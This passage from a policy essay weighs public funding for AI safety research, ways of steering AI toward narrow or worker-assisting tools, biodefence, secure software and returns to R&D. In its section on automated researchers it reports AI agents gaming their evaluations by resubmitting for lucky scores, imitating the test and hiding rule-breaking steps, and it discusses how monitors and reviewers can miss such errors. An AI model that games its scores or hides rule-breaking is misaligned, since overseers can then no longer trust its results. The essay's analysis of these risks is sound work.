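| Research cuts the risk each year by | Risk after one year | Risk after three years | Reduction from two more years |
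|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 17.1% | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5 points |
| 90% | 2% | 0.02% | 2.0 points |

Two more years are worth about four times as much when research cuts the risk by 50% a year as when it cuts it by 5%. Raising that rate from 5% to 50% is also worth more with three years available (14.6 percentage points) than with one (9 points). This no longer holds when research is so fast that little danger remains after a year.

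*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models time and research together in more detail, based largely on guesses by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people lose control of it. A regulator wants to keep the danger close to 1% a month or lower and delay progress by no more than 12 months. Without better safety methods, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip used for safety research, they need about 17 of the 30 months available. If research is half as productive, they need about 34 months, and the regulator must exceed either its risk limit or its delay limit.

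Gan looks most closely at a rule under which a company puts all its compute into safety research first and develops stronger AI afterwards. Compute quadruples each year in the model, so a company that starts a year late can keep to its original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half. At the lowest productivity for which this works, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

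A company could also do more safety research without slowing capability research, by taking chips away from customers. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, doing this early cuts the risk from 75% to 51%. For the same loss to customers, none of the tested rules that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by more than one additional percentage point. Early research helps this much because its results protect people from every later model.

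Gan therefore wants the research done early, while Bostrom wants much of it done late. Gan's main scenario assumes that researchers learn equally fast from weak and strong models, and Bostrom assumes that they learn fastest from the finished system. Amodei's claim that today's models already misbehave in ways researchers can learn from supports starting now, but it doesn't show that the lessons will apply to a superintelligence. So a government might sensibly fund research early and keep the option of pausing later.

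### How quickly the field could use more money

In all these models, somebody has to turn money and time into safety. If the United States spent 1% of its GDP on this, about $290 billion a year, it could pay for 290,000 researchers at $1 million each, including compute. But new researchers need experienced ones to train them. If the field began with 1,000 good researchers and doubled every year, it would take more than eight years to reach that size, and the danger might arrive before then. Money spent faster than the field could grow would go to weaker projects, higher salaries or more chips.

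The field can probably use more funding than it has now, since Britain's Alignment Project turned down most of its applicants. But part of Resolution's grant depends on how well it hires, so good people may be hard to find even at that scale. Both are reasons to prefer a budget that starts soon and grows steadily over one that jumps to 1% of GDP.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Safety research can also hasten the launch of a dangerous system. Suppose the risk from an AI system starts at 20% and halves each year, and a company will launch the system in two years, when the risk will be 5%. A public programme that improves the research so that the risk falls by 60% a year would cut the risk at launch to 3.2%. But if the same research makes AI more capable and brings the launch forward by six months, the risk at launch will be about 5.1%, slightly higher than without the programme.

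It is hard to tell how common such capability spillover is. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety tests with the models' general abilities and found that the two often rose together. A better safety score may come only from a more capable model, so a company could present ordinary progress as safety research.

Newer work separates safety gains from capability gains more carefully, but not completely. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) trained models to behave better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and rejected any method that clearly made them worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Many methods passed, so developers can fix some bad behaviour without giving up much ability. But the check tested only for losses, so a method that made a model more capable would also have passed. In Gan's model,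 spillover makes it much harder for a regulator to choose a rule in advance, because it changes both the danger and the rule's cost.

### What automated researchers can do

AI could ease the shortage of safety researchers by doing some of the research itself. Chen and his co-authors, two of them at Anthropic, tested this on ten known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each one, five AI agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could see their scores and each other's results, and worked for up to 48 hours.

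The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Improvements from training against a single test did not carry over to others, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods while the people could not, and their best result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips they trained on, compared with $150 for a person. At that price, $1 billion would keep about 28,500 agents running continuously for a year.

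The monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and nobody knows how many cases they missed. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the test, and others hid steps that broke the rules. This kind of cheating is fairly easy to look for when the task has a clear score.

Much alignment research has no such score. A researcher might have to judge whether an argument about a future superintelligence is correct, with no way to test it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe a dangerous system was safe. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help.

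Adding reviewers may not catch many more errors. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% get past all of them (0.2³). If all three miss the same errors, 20% still get through. Copies of one AI model are likely to miss many of the same errors. Money can pay for thousands more automated reviewers, but they will make research safer only if they catch errors that the others miss.

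## Redirecting AI toward other kinds of systems and uses

Paying for safety research leaves companies free to build the same kind of AI as before. A government could also try to change what they build, much as energy prices have changed other products. When those prices were stable, air conditioner makers mostly found ways to sell their machines more cheaply, but after oil prices jumped, they made the machines more efficient. They could work on a different problem without having to invent more slowly.

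### How researchers choose what to improve

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, cite a study of air conditioners as evidence that prices guide research. In their model, a dirty technology, such as fossil fuels, competes with a clean one. A fixed number of scientists choose to improve whichever they expect to be more profitable.

Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, and scientists are equally likely to succeed at improving either. Suppose also that buyers use about 3% more of one, relative to the other, when its relative price falls by 1% (an elasticity of substitution of 3). Three things then affect the profit from clean research, compared with dirty research:

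- Scientists build on earlier work, so an improvement to the less advanced technology adds only half as much (× 0.5).
- Clean energy is scarcer and more expensive, which makes each improvement worth more (× 2).
- Fewer people work with clean technology, so the market for better machines is smaller (× 0.4).

Clean research therefore pays about 40% as much as dirty research (0.5 × 2 × 0.4). So all the scientists work on dirty technology, which widens the gap and gives the next scientists even more reason to do the same. If the two technologies were closer substitutes, with an elasticity of 10, clean research would pay less than 2% as much.

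A government can break the pattern by subsidising clean research. Adding about 150% to the profits from clean research makes it as attractive as dirty research, and adding slightly more makes all the scientists switch. If clean technology then improves by 2% a year while dirty technology stands still, it catches up after 35 years. The government can then end the subsidy, because clean research has become more profitable. If the government waits ten years before starting, the subsidy has to begin at about 230% and last 45 years.

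Acemoglu and colleagues find that a temporary subsidy for clean research is enough only if clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes, which with their parameter values means an elasticity of substitution of at least 1.5. Otherwise economic growth keeps increasing the use of dirty technology even after research has moved to clean technology, and the government has to intervene permanently. They recommend taxing pollution as well as subsidising clean research. In one of their examples, a government that relied on the tax alone would have to set it 40 times higher at first.

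In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Philippe Aghion and other economists studied car industry patents from 80 countries. They found that companies facing higher fuel prices patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion engine technology. Companies also tended to continue with whichever kind they had worked on before. This is good evidence that governments can influence the direction of research, at least where they can tax something as easy to measure as fuel.

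AI improves much faster than 2% a year, so a change of direction might take years rather than decades. But a temporary subsidy is less reliable for AI than for energy. In the climate model, improving coal plants does not improve solar panels. An assistant that helps a programmer and an agent that replaces one can run on the same underlying AI model, so research on either can improve both. If subsidised research on assistants improves agents just as much, assistants never catch up and the government has to keep paying the subsidy.

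### AI that assists workers

Acemoglu has also written about the direction of AI, mainly because of its effect on jobs. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine two AI tools for repairing aircraft. One would make a mechanic's training less valuable by giving such detailed instructions that an untrained person could do the job, until robots were good enough to take over. The other would make that training more valuable by analysing a trained mechanic's photographs and measurements, suggesting what to test next, and creating practice cases.

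In their view, only technologies that create new tasks for people are always pro-worker. For example, computer networks gave electricians new kinds of cabling to plan and install. Tools that make workers faster, or let less skilled people do expert work, can help some workers and hurt others.

Some advocates of redirecting AI think it is often better suited to assisting people than replacing them. An autonomous system has to be right nearly every time, whereas a doctor can benefit from an assistant that is sometimes wrong. This argument holds for unreliable AI but gets weaker as AI makes fewer mistakes.

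Companies may prefer to replace workers with machines even when doing so is bad for the economy as a whole. Suppose a worker at a very profitable company earns $60,000 a year but could earn (and produce) only $40,000 elsewhere, and a machine that does the same job costs $50,000 a year. The company saves $10,000 by using the machine. But the machine uses $50,000 of resources to free a worker who produces only $40,000 elsewhere, so the economy loses $10,000. The worker loses $20,000, half of which goes to the company.

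Acemoglu and colleagues also blame habit and ideology for what they see as the market's neglect of pro-worker AI. The leading AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and many researchers consider AGI the field's highest goal. But Acemoglu and colleagues admit that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how much investment goes into each kind of AI, so their evidence for this neglect is mostly anecdotal.

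One proposal for encouraging pro-worker AI lists nine kinds of policy. The most direct is for governments to support AI assistants for teachers and medical staff, since the United States spends about 18% of GDP on health care and 6% on education. Governments could also fund pro-worker AI through grants and competitions, and change taxes that favour machines over people. Other suggestions include hiring AI experts into government, giving workers more say over technology, and protecting workers' expertise from being copied without payment.

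The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, argues that their definition contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill can lower the pay of those who already had it. Schools did this by teaching everyone to read, and nobody calls that bad for workers. Gans also thinks a technology's effects are too hard to predict, and that the nine policies have no clear connection to a market failure. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) likewise argues that millions of business decisions determine what happens to jobs.

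The difficulty of predicting how tools will be used is a serious problem for any government choosing which ones to fund. Acemoglu and his co-authors describe an assistant that guides cleaners, many of them disabled, through their work and checks the results. They guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They can't say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant in the same way.

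A government can tax workers and machines more evenly without predicting the future, though. If a worker and a machine both cost $50,000 before tax, and taxes add 25% to the worker's cost but 5% to the machine's, a company will choose the machine even if it does up to 16% less work. Taxing both at the same rate would help workers, and officials wouldn't have to decide which AI products are good for them.

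### How long steering would remain useful

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had been working on a similar idea for several years. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2020), they asked which innovations increase demand for workers, and gave intelligent assistants as an example. In their framework, it matters whether the technology complements workers, how much of the product's value goes to labour, and whether the workers affected are rich or poor.

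An AI assistant's effect on employment also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall, so the same assistant can increase employment in one industry and reduce it in another. Suppose an assistant doubles each worker's output and the price of the product halves. The industry then needs 29% fewer workers if customers buy 41% more, but 41% more workers if customers buy 183% more.

In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek lists ways to steer AI. Governments could tax labour less, perhaps tax technologies that only replace workers, and require applicants for public research money to assess the effect on jobs. Workers could have representatives in company decisions. He also thinks many developers would build more helpful products if they understood how their design choices affect workers.

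Korinek doubts that steering technology will be enough forever. In a 2026 version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that steering is most useful where social safety nets work badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more useful, but beyond a certain point it becomes less useful and redistribution matters more. If a worker costs $60,000 a year and an equally good machine costs $55,000, keeping the job costs an extra $5,000 a year. If the machine's cost falls to $5,000, keeping the job costs an extra $55,000, and the government could use the machine and give people the savings instead. Work also brings status, meaning and friendships, so money alone may not replace it. Korinek suggests a universal income that starts small and grows as more of the economy's income comes from sources other than labour.

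None of these policies is mainly about safety. A worker who checks an AI's output may catch a dangerous mistake, but an AI assistant that makes a virologist's skills more valuable can also help someone build a weapon. The company that sells the assistant may also keep training more powerful models.

### Powerful but narrow tools

*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes a change of direction that deals with the danger more directly, with indefinite limits on how much compute developers may use to train a neural network and on how fast they may run it. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

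Aguirre would set the training limit near GPT-4's level, about 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The speed limit would keep a model close to the pace of human thought. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 needed about 5.6 × 10^14 operations per token. Aguirre estimates that a model needs to produce about seven tokens a second to keep up with a person, which for GPT-4 comes to roughly 4 × 10^15 operations a second.

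Developers could still build narrow systems that are much better than people at particular tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Aguirre also suggests having a general model of roughly human ability coordinate many tools. The parts would exchange messages in ordinary language so that people could follow what they were doing. No single part would be very general, better than people and impossible for people to inspect all at once.

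Aguirre claims that people could get nearly all the benefits they want from AI within these limits. He thinks such systems would probably be good enough to pursue the United Nations' development goals, and might also lead to many cures and new energy sources, though more slowly. If some benefit required superhuman general AI, people could build that later, once they knew how to do so safely. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of extraordinary economic growth.

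Nobody has measured what share "nearly all" would be. Slower cures would also mean more deaths, as Bostrom points out. But events since 2024 support Aguirre's view that developers could do a lot with a fixed amount of training compute. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B both used about half his limit or less, yet reason much better than the original GPT-4. Unfortunately, this also means his limit, like the treaty's cap, would allow increasingly capable general models.

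### Whether general systems would win anyway

General AI has a commercial advantage because one model can do many jobs. If a company spends $1 billion training a model that does 1,000 jobs acceptably, it has spent $1 million per job. A rival that spends $5 million on a tool for one of those jobs has to make the tool much better at it, or charge much more, to recover its costs.

Narrow tools can still outperform general systems when developers have plenty of data and a clear way to score the results, as AlphaFold's developers did. They do worse when a task looks narrow but requires broad knowledge, such as driving, where a car has to deal with all kinds of unexpected events. Even superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents that found weaknesses no good human player would have.

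Aguirre accepts that a collection of tools may take more work to build and be less powerful than one huge general model, but he argues that the compute limit would keep the huge model out of the competition. Without a limit, subsidies for narrow tools would have to overcome the general model's advantage in every market where the two compete. The narrow-tool proposal therefore still faces the problems of slowing AI development, because somebody would have to enforce the limit, including in China.

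Another objection is that people can easily turn tools into agents. A language model on its own only produces text, but a developer can write a short program that gives the model a goal, carries out the action it suggests, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next action. Aguirre himself notes that such programs can turn language models into agents.

The danger depends on what the tool can do. A protein predictor in such a loop can only predict more proteins, although that could still help someone design a toxin. A general model can write programs, send messages and call on other tools. Aguirre's combined systems could therefore be both general and superhuman even if no single part was both.

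His speed limit may not help much either, because it applies to each network separately. A thousand copies running at human speed could do almost three years of one person's work in a day, if they could divide it up efficiently. Readable messages would give people some control, but only if people had time to read them. If each copy sent one message a minute and a person could check 200 an hour, a thousand copies would need 300 people checking at all times. Governments would have to limit the number of copies working together as well as the speed of each one.

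### The Genesis Mission

The US government is already trying to direct AI toward public goals through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to double the country's research output. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, July 2026) listed contributions from more than 15 agencies. Researchers will use AI to look for the causes of childhood cancer, make the electricity grid more reliable, discover new materials and detect biological threats early. They will also use it to design conventional and nuclear weapon components.

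The Energy Department chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, Stan reports, so fewer than 6% succeeded. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. These projects account for only a small part of the $5 billion. Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026) values that funding call at $293 million, an average of about $1 million per project. The largest award is $60 million over three years for nuclear energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department can still withdraw any award during negotiations. The rest of the $5 billion includes other research funding, and agencies are also contributing data and access to their facilities.

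The Genesis Mission probably increases demand for AI more than it redirects AI development. To redirect it, the mission would have to draw researchers or chips away from other kinds of AI. But most of the projects pay scientists in other fields to use AI, and the Department of Energy will give them access to advanced models supplied by its industry partners. This could bring general-purpose AI companies new customers. One of the mission's challenges is to develop more efficient AI chips, which would make every kind of model cheaper to train. Even the full $5 billion is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have announced for data centres.

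Some parts of the mission fit Aguirre's proposal. Agencies will open up specialised data on cancer, materials and plants, which scientists can use to train narrow models. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that scientists had built over decades, so sharing data may do more for narrow AI than subsidising its use. The mission fits less well with the aim of assisting workers. It will pay for laboratories where AI and robots run experiments by themselves, which could replace technicians as well as help scientists. Korinek recommends a requirement to assess effects on jobs, but neither the White House nor the Energy Department mentions one.

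The Genesis Mission may also be steering science toward AI. Riddle's NPR report, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, describes the case of Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale. In January, officials told him they were ending the programme that had funded him. His laboratory already used AI to design genomes, so he proposed that work to the Genesis Mission and won funding. This is only one case, but when other grants are disappearing, researchers have a strong reason to add AI to their plans whether or not it is the best method. The historian Patrick McCray told Riddle that the projects are worthwhile but leave out large areas of science. He found that the White House's accompanying report on the future of science refers to AI more than 100 times and never mentions climate.

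## The case for public investment in other technologies

The Genesis Mission is based on the assumption that AI is a good way to speed up other research. People who would rather fund other technologies directly make two separate arguments. The first is that certain technologies would protect people from AI's dangers, so governments should have them ready before AI becomes more powerful. The second is that fields such as clean energy and medicine deserve the money for their own sake, or could bring the benefits AI companies promise with less risk. A new cancer drug fits only the second argument, because it wouldn't protect anyone from AI.

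### Building protection first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued for differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Differential technology development* that governments could use this idea when they set research priorities and regulate technology. A working-paper version distinguishes technologies that make another technology less dangerous from safer substitutes for it. Its main precedent is low-emission energy, which governments have favoured over fossil fuels. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, cites a much older precedent, the Mohists of ancient China, who taught cities how to defend themselves in the hope of making wars of conquest impractical.

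The order in which technologies arrive can greatly affect the risk they pose. Suppose a technology becomes dangerous in five years, a complete defence arrives in 15, and each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total chance is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). Bringing the defence forward by five years cuts this to about 10%, as does delaying the danger by five years. Doing both removes the gap. A government that can't slow AI could still reduce the danger by speeding up defences, although few real defences are complete.

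Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of this idea d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential (Buterin, *d/acc*, 2025). He is enthusiastic about most technology but wants people to focus on the kinds that help them defend themselves. He also wants defences that don't require everyone to trust a central authority.

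His test is whether a technology favours defence or attack. According to ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, he thinks the darkest periods in history tend to come when attackers have a large advantage, for instance when making a virus is easier than developing a vaccine. Comparing costs is one way to make the test more exact. Suppose a $1 million attack takes $10 million to prevent. A technology that raises the cost of the attack to $5 million and lowers the cost of defence to $5 million clearly favours defence. But a technology that halves both costs is dangerous even though the ratio stays the same, because more people can afford to attack.

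*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a LessWrong post, objects that d/acc depends on inventors continuing to choose defensive technologies, and to praise others who do, long after its current supporters have died. Incentives usually shape culture, so people may stop doing this when something else pays better. This is a good reason to involve governments, which can pay for defences that no customer wants to buy.

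### Protection against pandemics

AI could help someone design a virus, and an AI system that had escaped human control might use one too. Defences against infection would help in both cases, as well as against natural diseases. Governments can build these defences without knowing whether any particular AI model is safe.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021) estimates that its most ambitious programme would cost about $10 billion a year. The commission is a private organisation that assesses American defences against biological threats. According to HSDL's summary, *Biodefense Plan to End Pandemic Threats*, the goals are for authorities to trace any new pathogen from its source, send tests to every household within days of detecting it, and already have effective treatments.

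Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, an outbreak that has reached 64,000 people was at 1,000 just 24 days earlier. Health officials might be able to trace the contacts of 1,000 people, but not of 64,000.

Cleaning indoor air could slow an outbreak before anyone had identified the virus. Filters remove virus particles from the air, and ultraviolet lamps make them harmless. Suppose ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour, and filters add the equivalent of six more changes. The concentration of virus falls to a quarter (2/8). If 70% of infections happen in such rooms, and the risk falls in proportion to the concentration, each infected person infects 52.5% fewer people on average (0.7 × 0.75). Someone who would have infected two others now infects 0.95 on average, so the outbreak shrinks. Clean air would do little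 against a disease that spreads through touch, food or insects.

The equipment could cost more than the research. American commercial buildings have roughly 100 billion square feet of floor space, so equipping them all at an assumed $1 per square foot would cost $100 billion, or ten years of the commission's whole budget. A government could start with hospitals, schools and public transport.

Whether $10 billion a year is good value depends mainly on how likely a severe pandemic is. If a pandemic that would do $10 trillion of damage has a 1% chance of starting each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, and the programme pays for itself if it prevents a tenth of that loss.

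The commission also claimed that its programme would effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. That was very optimistic even in January 2021, and Congress is now debating much smaller sums. *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that a House committee approved an extra $184 million for readiness and emerging threats at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but cut $237 million from a programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies.

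### Secure software

Safer software would make it harder for AI agents, or criminals using them, to take over other people's computers. Much of the world's software is written in C and C++, older programming languages that let a program write to the wrong part of a computer's memory. Wallach (2026) illustrates this with a short program that checks a password. The program reserves space for eight characters, and a longer input overwrites the memory that records whether the password was correct, so an attacker can get in without knowing it.

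Rust, a newer programming language, prevents most errors of this kind. *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Bradley and Sastry, proposes rewriting 100 million lines of widely used open-source code in Rust before 2030, with $100 million from the US government. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, published the plan in a series of projects to prepare for advanced AI. The work would concentrate on libraries (code that many other programs reuse) with few maintainers and a history of serious flaws.

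The budget is only $1 per line. A programmer who costs $150 an hour could spend 24 seconds on each line, so AI would have to do nearly all the work. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software* reports that AI tools can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines if people supervise them. The project would need 20,000 translations of that size, which would have to fit together and remain readable to the people who maintain them. Few Rust experts are available to check this. But AI coding tools have improved quickly, so the 5,000-line limit may not last. The Pentagon's research agency already funds work on the problem through a programme called TRACTOR, in which six teams have been trying different methods since June 2025.

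Memory errors account for about 70% of software vulnerabilities, but an attacker may need only one of the remaining 30%. If a system has ten exploitable flaws, and rewriting the code has an independent 70% chance of removing each, the chance that none remain is about 3% (0.7^10). Attackers can also steal passwords or trick employees. Rewriting code would therefore make attacks slower and more expensive without preventing them all. That is still a large benefit for $100 million, about 1% of what the biodefence programme would cost in one year.

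### Clean energy, medicine and human intelligence

The argument from benefits doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, because cleaner energy would reduce air pollution and global warming either way. According to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026), Congress set aside $3.1 billion for energy efficiency and renewable energy in 2026, and $8.4 billion for the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds many fields besides energy. But better energy technology takes a long time to spread. If power plants last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, half of today's plants will still be running in 20 years.

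Medical research can save many lives even if it only brings a treatment forward slightly. For example, a strep A vaccine that prevented half of the roughly 500,000 deaths a year from the infection would save about 250,000 lives for every year it arrived sooner. If bringing it forward by one year cost $1 billion, the cost per life saved would be $4,000. The $1 billion is only a guess, and most research projects fail, but even with 100 equally expensive failures for each success, the cost would be about $400,000 per life, far below the $10 million that American agencies consider worth spending to save a life.

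Research on a particular vaccine or battery is also a safer way to get some of AI's promised benefits, because neither can copy itself or resist being switched off. The research has its own dangers, such as pathogens leaking from a laboratory, and it would bring fewer benefits than AI that worked as intended and could advance many fields at once.

A more radical proposal is to raise human intelligence. Supporters hope more capable people could solve alignment and other hard problems while humans remain in charge. The method closest to practical use is embryo selection, in which parents having fertility treatment choose an embryo partly by a genetic score that predicts intelligence.

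The gain for each child would be small with today's scores. Suppose predicted IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 2 points. The embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations above their average, a predicted gain of about 3 points. If every parent chose that embryo, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would nearly double, from about 0.13% to 0.26%. If only 1% of parents did, the number of such people would rise by less than 1%.

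It would also take too long to help with alignment if powerful AI is only a few years away. A child conceived in 2027 will turn 25 in about 2053. Gene editing might eventually achieve larger gains, but the children would take just as long to grow up. Drugs or brain implants could help adults sooner, but none is known to raise a healthy person's general intelligence by much.

Genetic enhancement of intelligence raises serious ethical objections. Future children can't consent, and genes linked to intelligence may affect their health in ways nobody understands. Rich families would probably benefit first, while others might feel pressure to follow. A government programme would be particularly troubling because governments once sterilised people they considered unintelligent. More intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Preventing lead poisoning and iodine deficiency, both of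 which harm children's mental development, avoids most of these problems, and doctors already understand its benefits.

### What research returns on average

Economists generally find that research is worth much more to society than it costs. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the average return for the whole economy. (This is Benjamin Jones, a different economist from the one who modelled safety spending.) They imagine that a country stops all innovation for one year and then carries on with the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but it is slightly poorer in every later year because each improvement arrives a year late. The benefit per dollar is:

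(g ÷ r) ÷ research spending as a share of GDP

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person that comes from innovation, and r is the discount rate, which makes future income count for less. The United States spends about 2.7% of GDP on research and development (R&D), and its income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. With a discount rate of 5%, each dollar spent on R&D brings about $13 of benefits (0.018 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 0.027).

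This method includes failed projects and avoids tracing each invention's effects on other companies. But it attributes all growth to R&D, when some comes from learning on the job, new businesses and investment in machines. If R&D causes only half of the growth and its benefits take ten years to arrive, the estimated return falls from $13 to about $4. ITIF's *Each Dollar of R&D Investment in the United States Returns $5* (2021) gives a similar figure from an earlier version of the research. The true return could also be higher, because GDP leaves out most of the value of better health and the benefits to other countries.

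The calculation covers companies and governments together. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that it therefore can't show whether government research does better or worse than the average.

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) looks directly at the government's share, using every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies: the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Politicians might raise research budgets because the economy is doing well, which would make research look more effective than it is. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore used the historical record and statistical controls to isolate changes that the state of the economy probably didn't cause. They then tracked business productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

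When a non-defence budget increase raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1%, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. The effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Some of the gain may have come from roads, schools and other public works that expanded at the same time, so Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted the estimated contribution of those works. They concluded that non-defence research had returned 140% to 210% a year on average.

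Their figures allow a rough check. The non-defence research stock is worth about 3.9% of GDP, so raising it by 1% costs 0.039% of GDP. They estimate that this raises output by about 0.06%. Each dollar added to the stock therefore raises annual output by about $1.50 (0.06 ÷ 0.039), a return of about 150%.

The exact figure is uncertain. The first version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a range of 150% to 300%. Most of the extra non-defence money in the data went to NASA, so the result is better evidence about space research than about vaccines or batteries. Results for defence research were inconclusive, perhaps because the benefits take more than 15 years to appear, or because secrecy limits how much civilians benefit. The second possibility is another reason for a public safety programme to publish as much as it can.

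### Where the next dollar should go

Scientists and officials presumably fund many of the best projects first, so extra spending returns less than the average. Suppose a 1% increase in research spending produces only 0.3% more benefit. An average return of $13 per dollar then implies a return of about $4 on the next dollar. That is still very good, but it is an average across all fields, and the next dollar might return $10 in one field and nothing in another.

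These studies also can't compare an AI safety programme with ordinary research. A successful safety programme would prevent a disaster, but a prevented disaster doesn't appear in GDP figures. A biodefence programme would have the same problem if no pandemic came.

A government should move money towards whichever field gets the most from the next dollar until the returns are equal. As an invented example, suppose that once yearly spending on AI safety has reached S billion dollars, another dollar returns 20/S dollars, while a dollar spent on pandemic protection always returns $4. A government with $8 billion should spend the first $5 billion on safety, at which point the return falls to $4, and the other $3 billion on pandemic protection. A strong case for AI safety therefore doesn't require spending the whole budget on it.

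### Federal research budgets

The White House wants to spend less on most civilian research, but Congress has largely refused. President Trump proposed cutting the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic science, by 57%. Congress gave the agency about $8.8 billion, down from $9.1 billion in 2025, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

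President Trump proposed cutting research funding again for 2027. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) lists cuts of 12.8% to the NIH, 15% to the Office of Science and 37% to ARPA-H, an agency that funds ambitious medical research. The table shows how committees in Congress responded to his proposed total budgets for two agencies, using figures from Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

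| Agency | 2026 budget | President's request for 2027 | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.83 billion |
| NASA | $24.4 billion | $18.8 billion | $24.4 billion | $24.9 billion |

The House figure for NASA includes a $1.3 billion cut to its science programmes, because the committee favoured human spaceflight. In mid-November the two chambers were still negotiating, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

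Scientists may not receive all the money that Congress approves. In July, members of Congress asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he didn't know the details. Riddle (2026) spoke to a NASA astrophysicist for *President Trump aimed to cut science funding*. The astrophysicist's mission had kept its funding, but many colleagues had resigned. A laboratory can't quickly replace experienced people when its budget is restored.

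AI is drawing some public money away from other research. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the Genesis Mission's money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Much larger sums may go to hardware. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* mentions a $46 billion request for government-owned AI infrastructure, more than five times the NSF's yearly budget. Scientific American's *Trump administration proposes massive budget cuts to science* reports that the president's plan would cut even the NSF's basic AI research, by 32%, while expanding applied work at the defence and energy departments.

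There is less evidence about how many researchers have left other fields for AI. Some surely have, because AI companies pay far more than universities. But the NASA resignations followed pressure to cut staff, and they are not evidence that the people who resigned went to work on AI.

### Whether AI will overtake the alternatives

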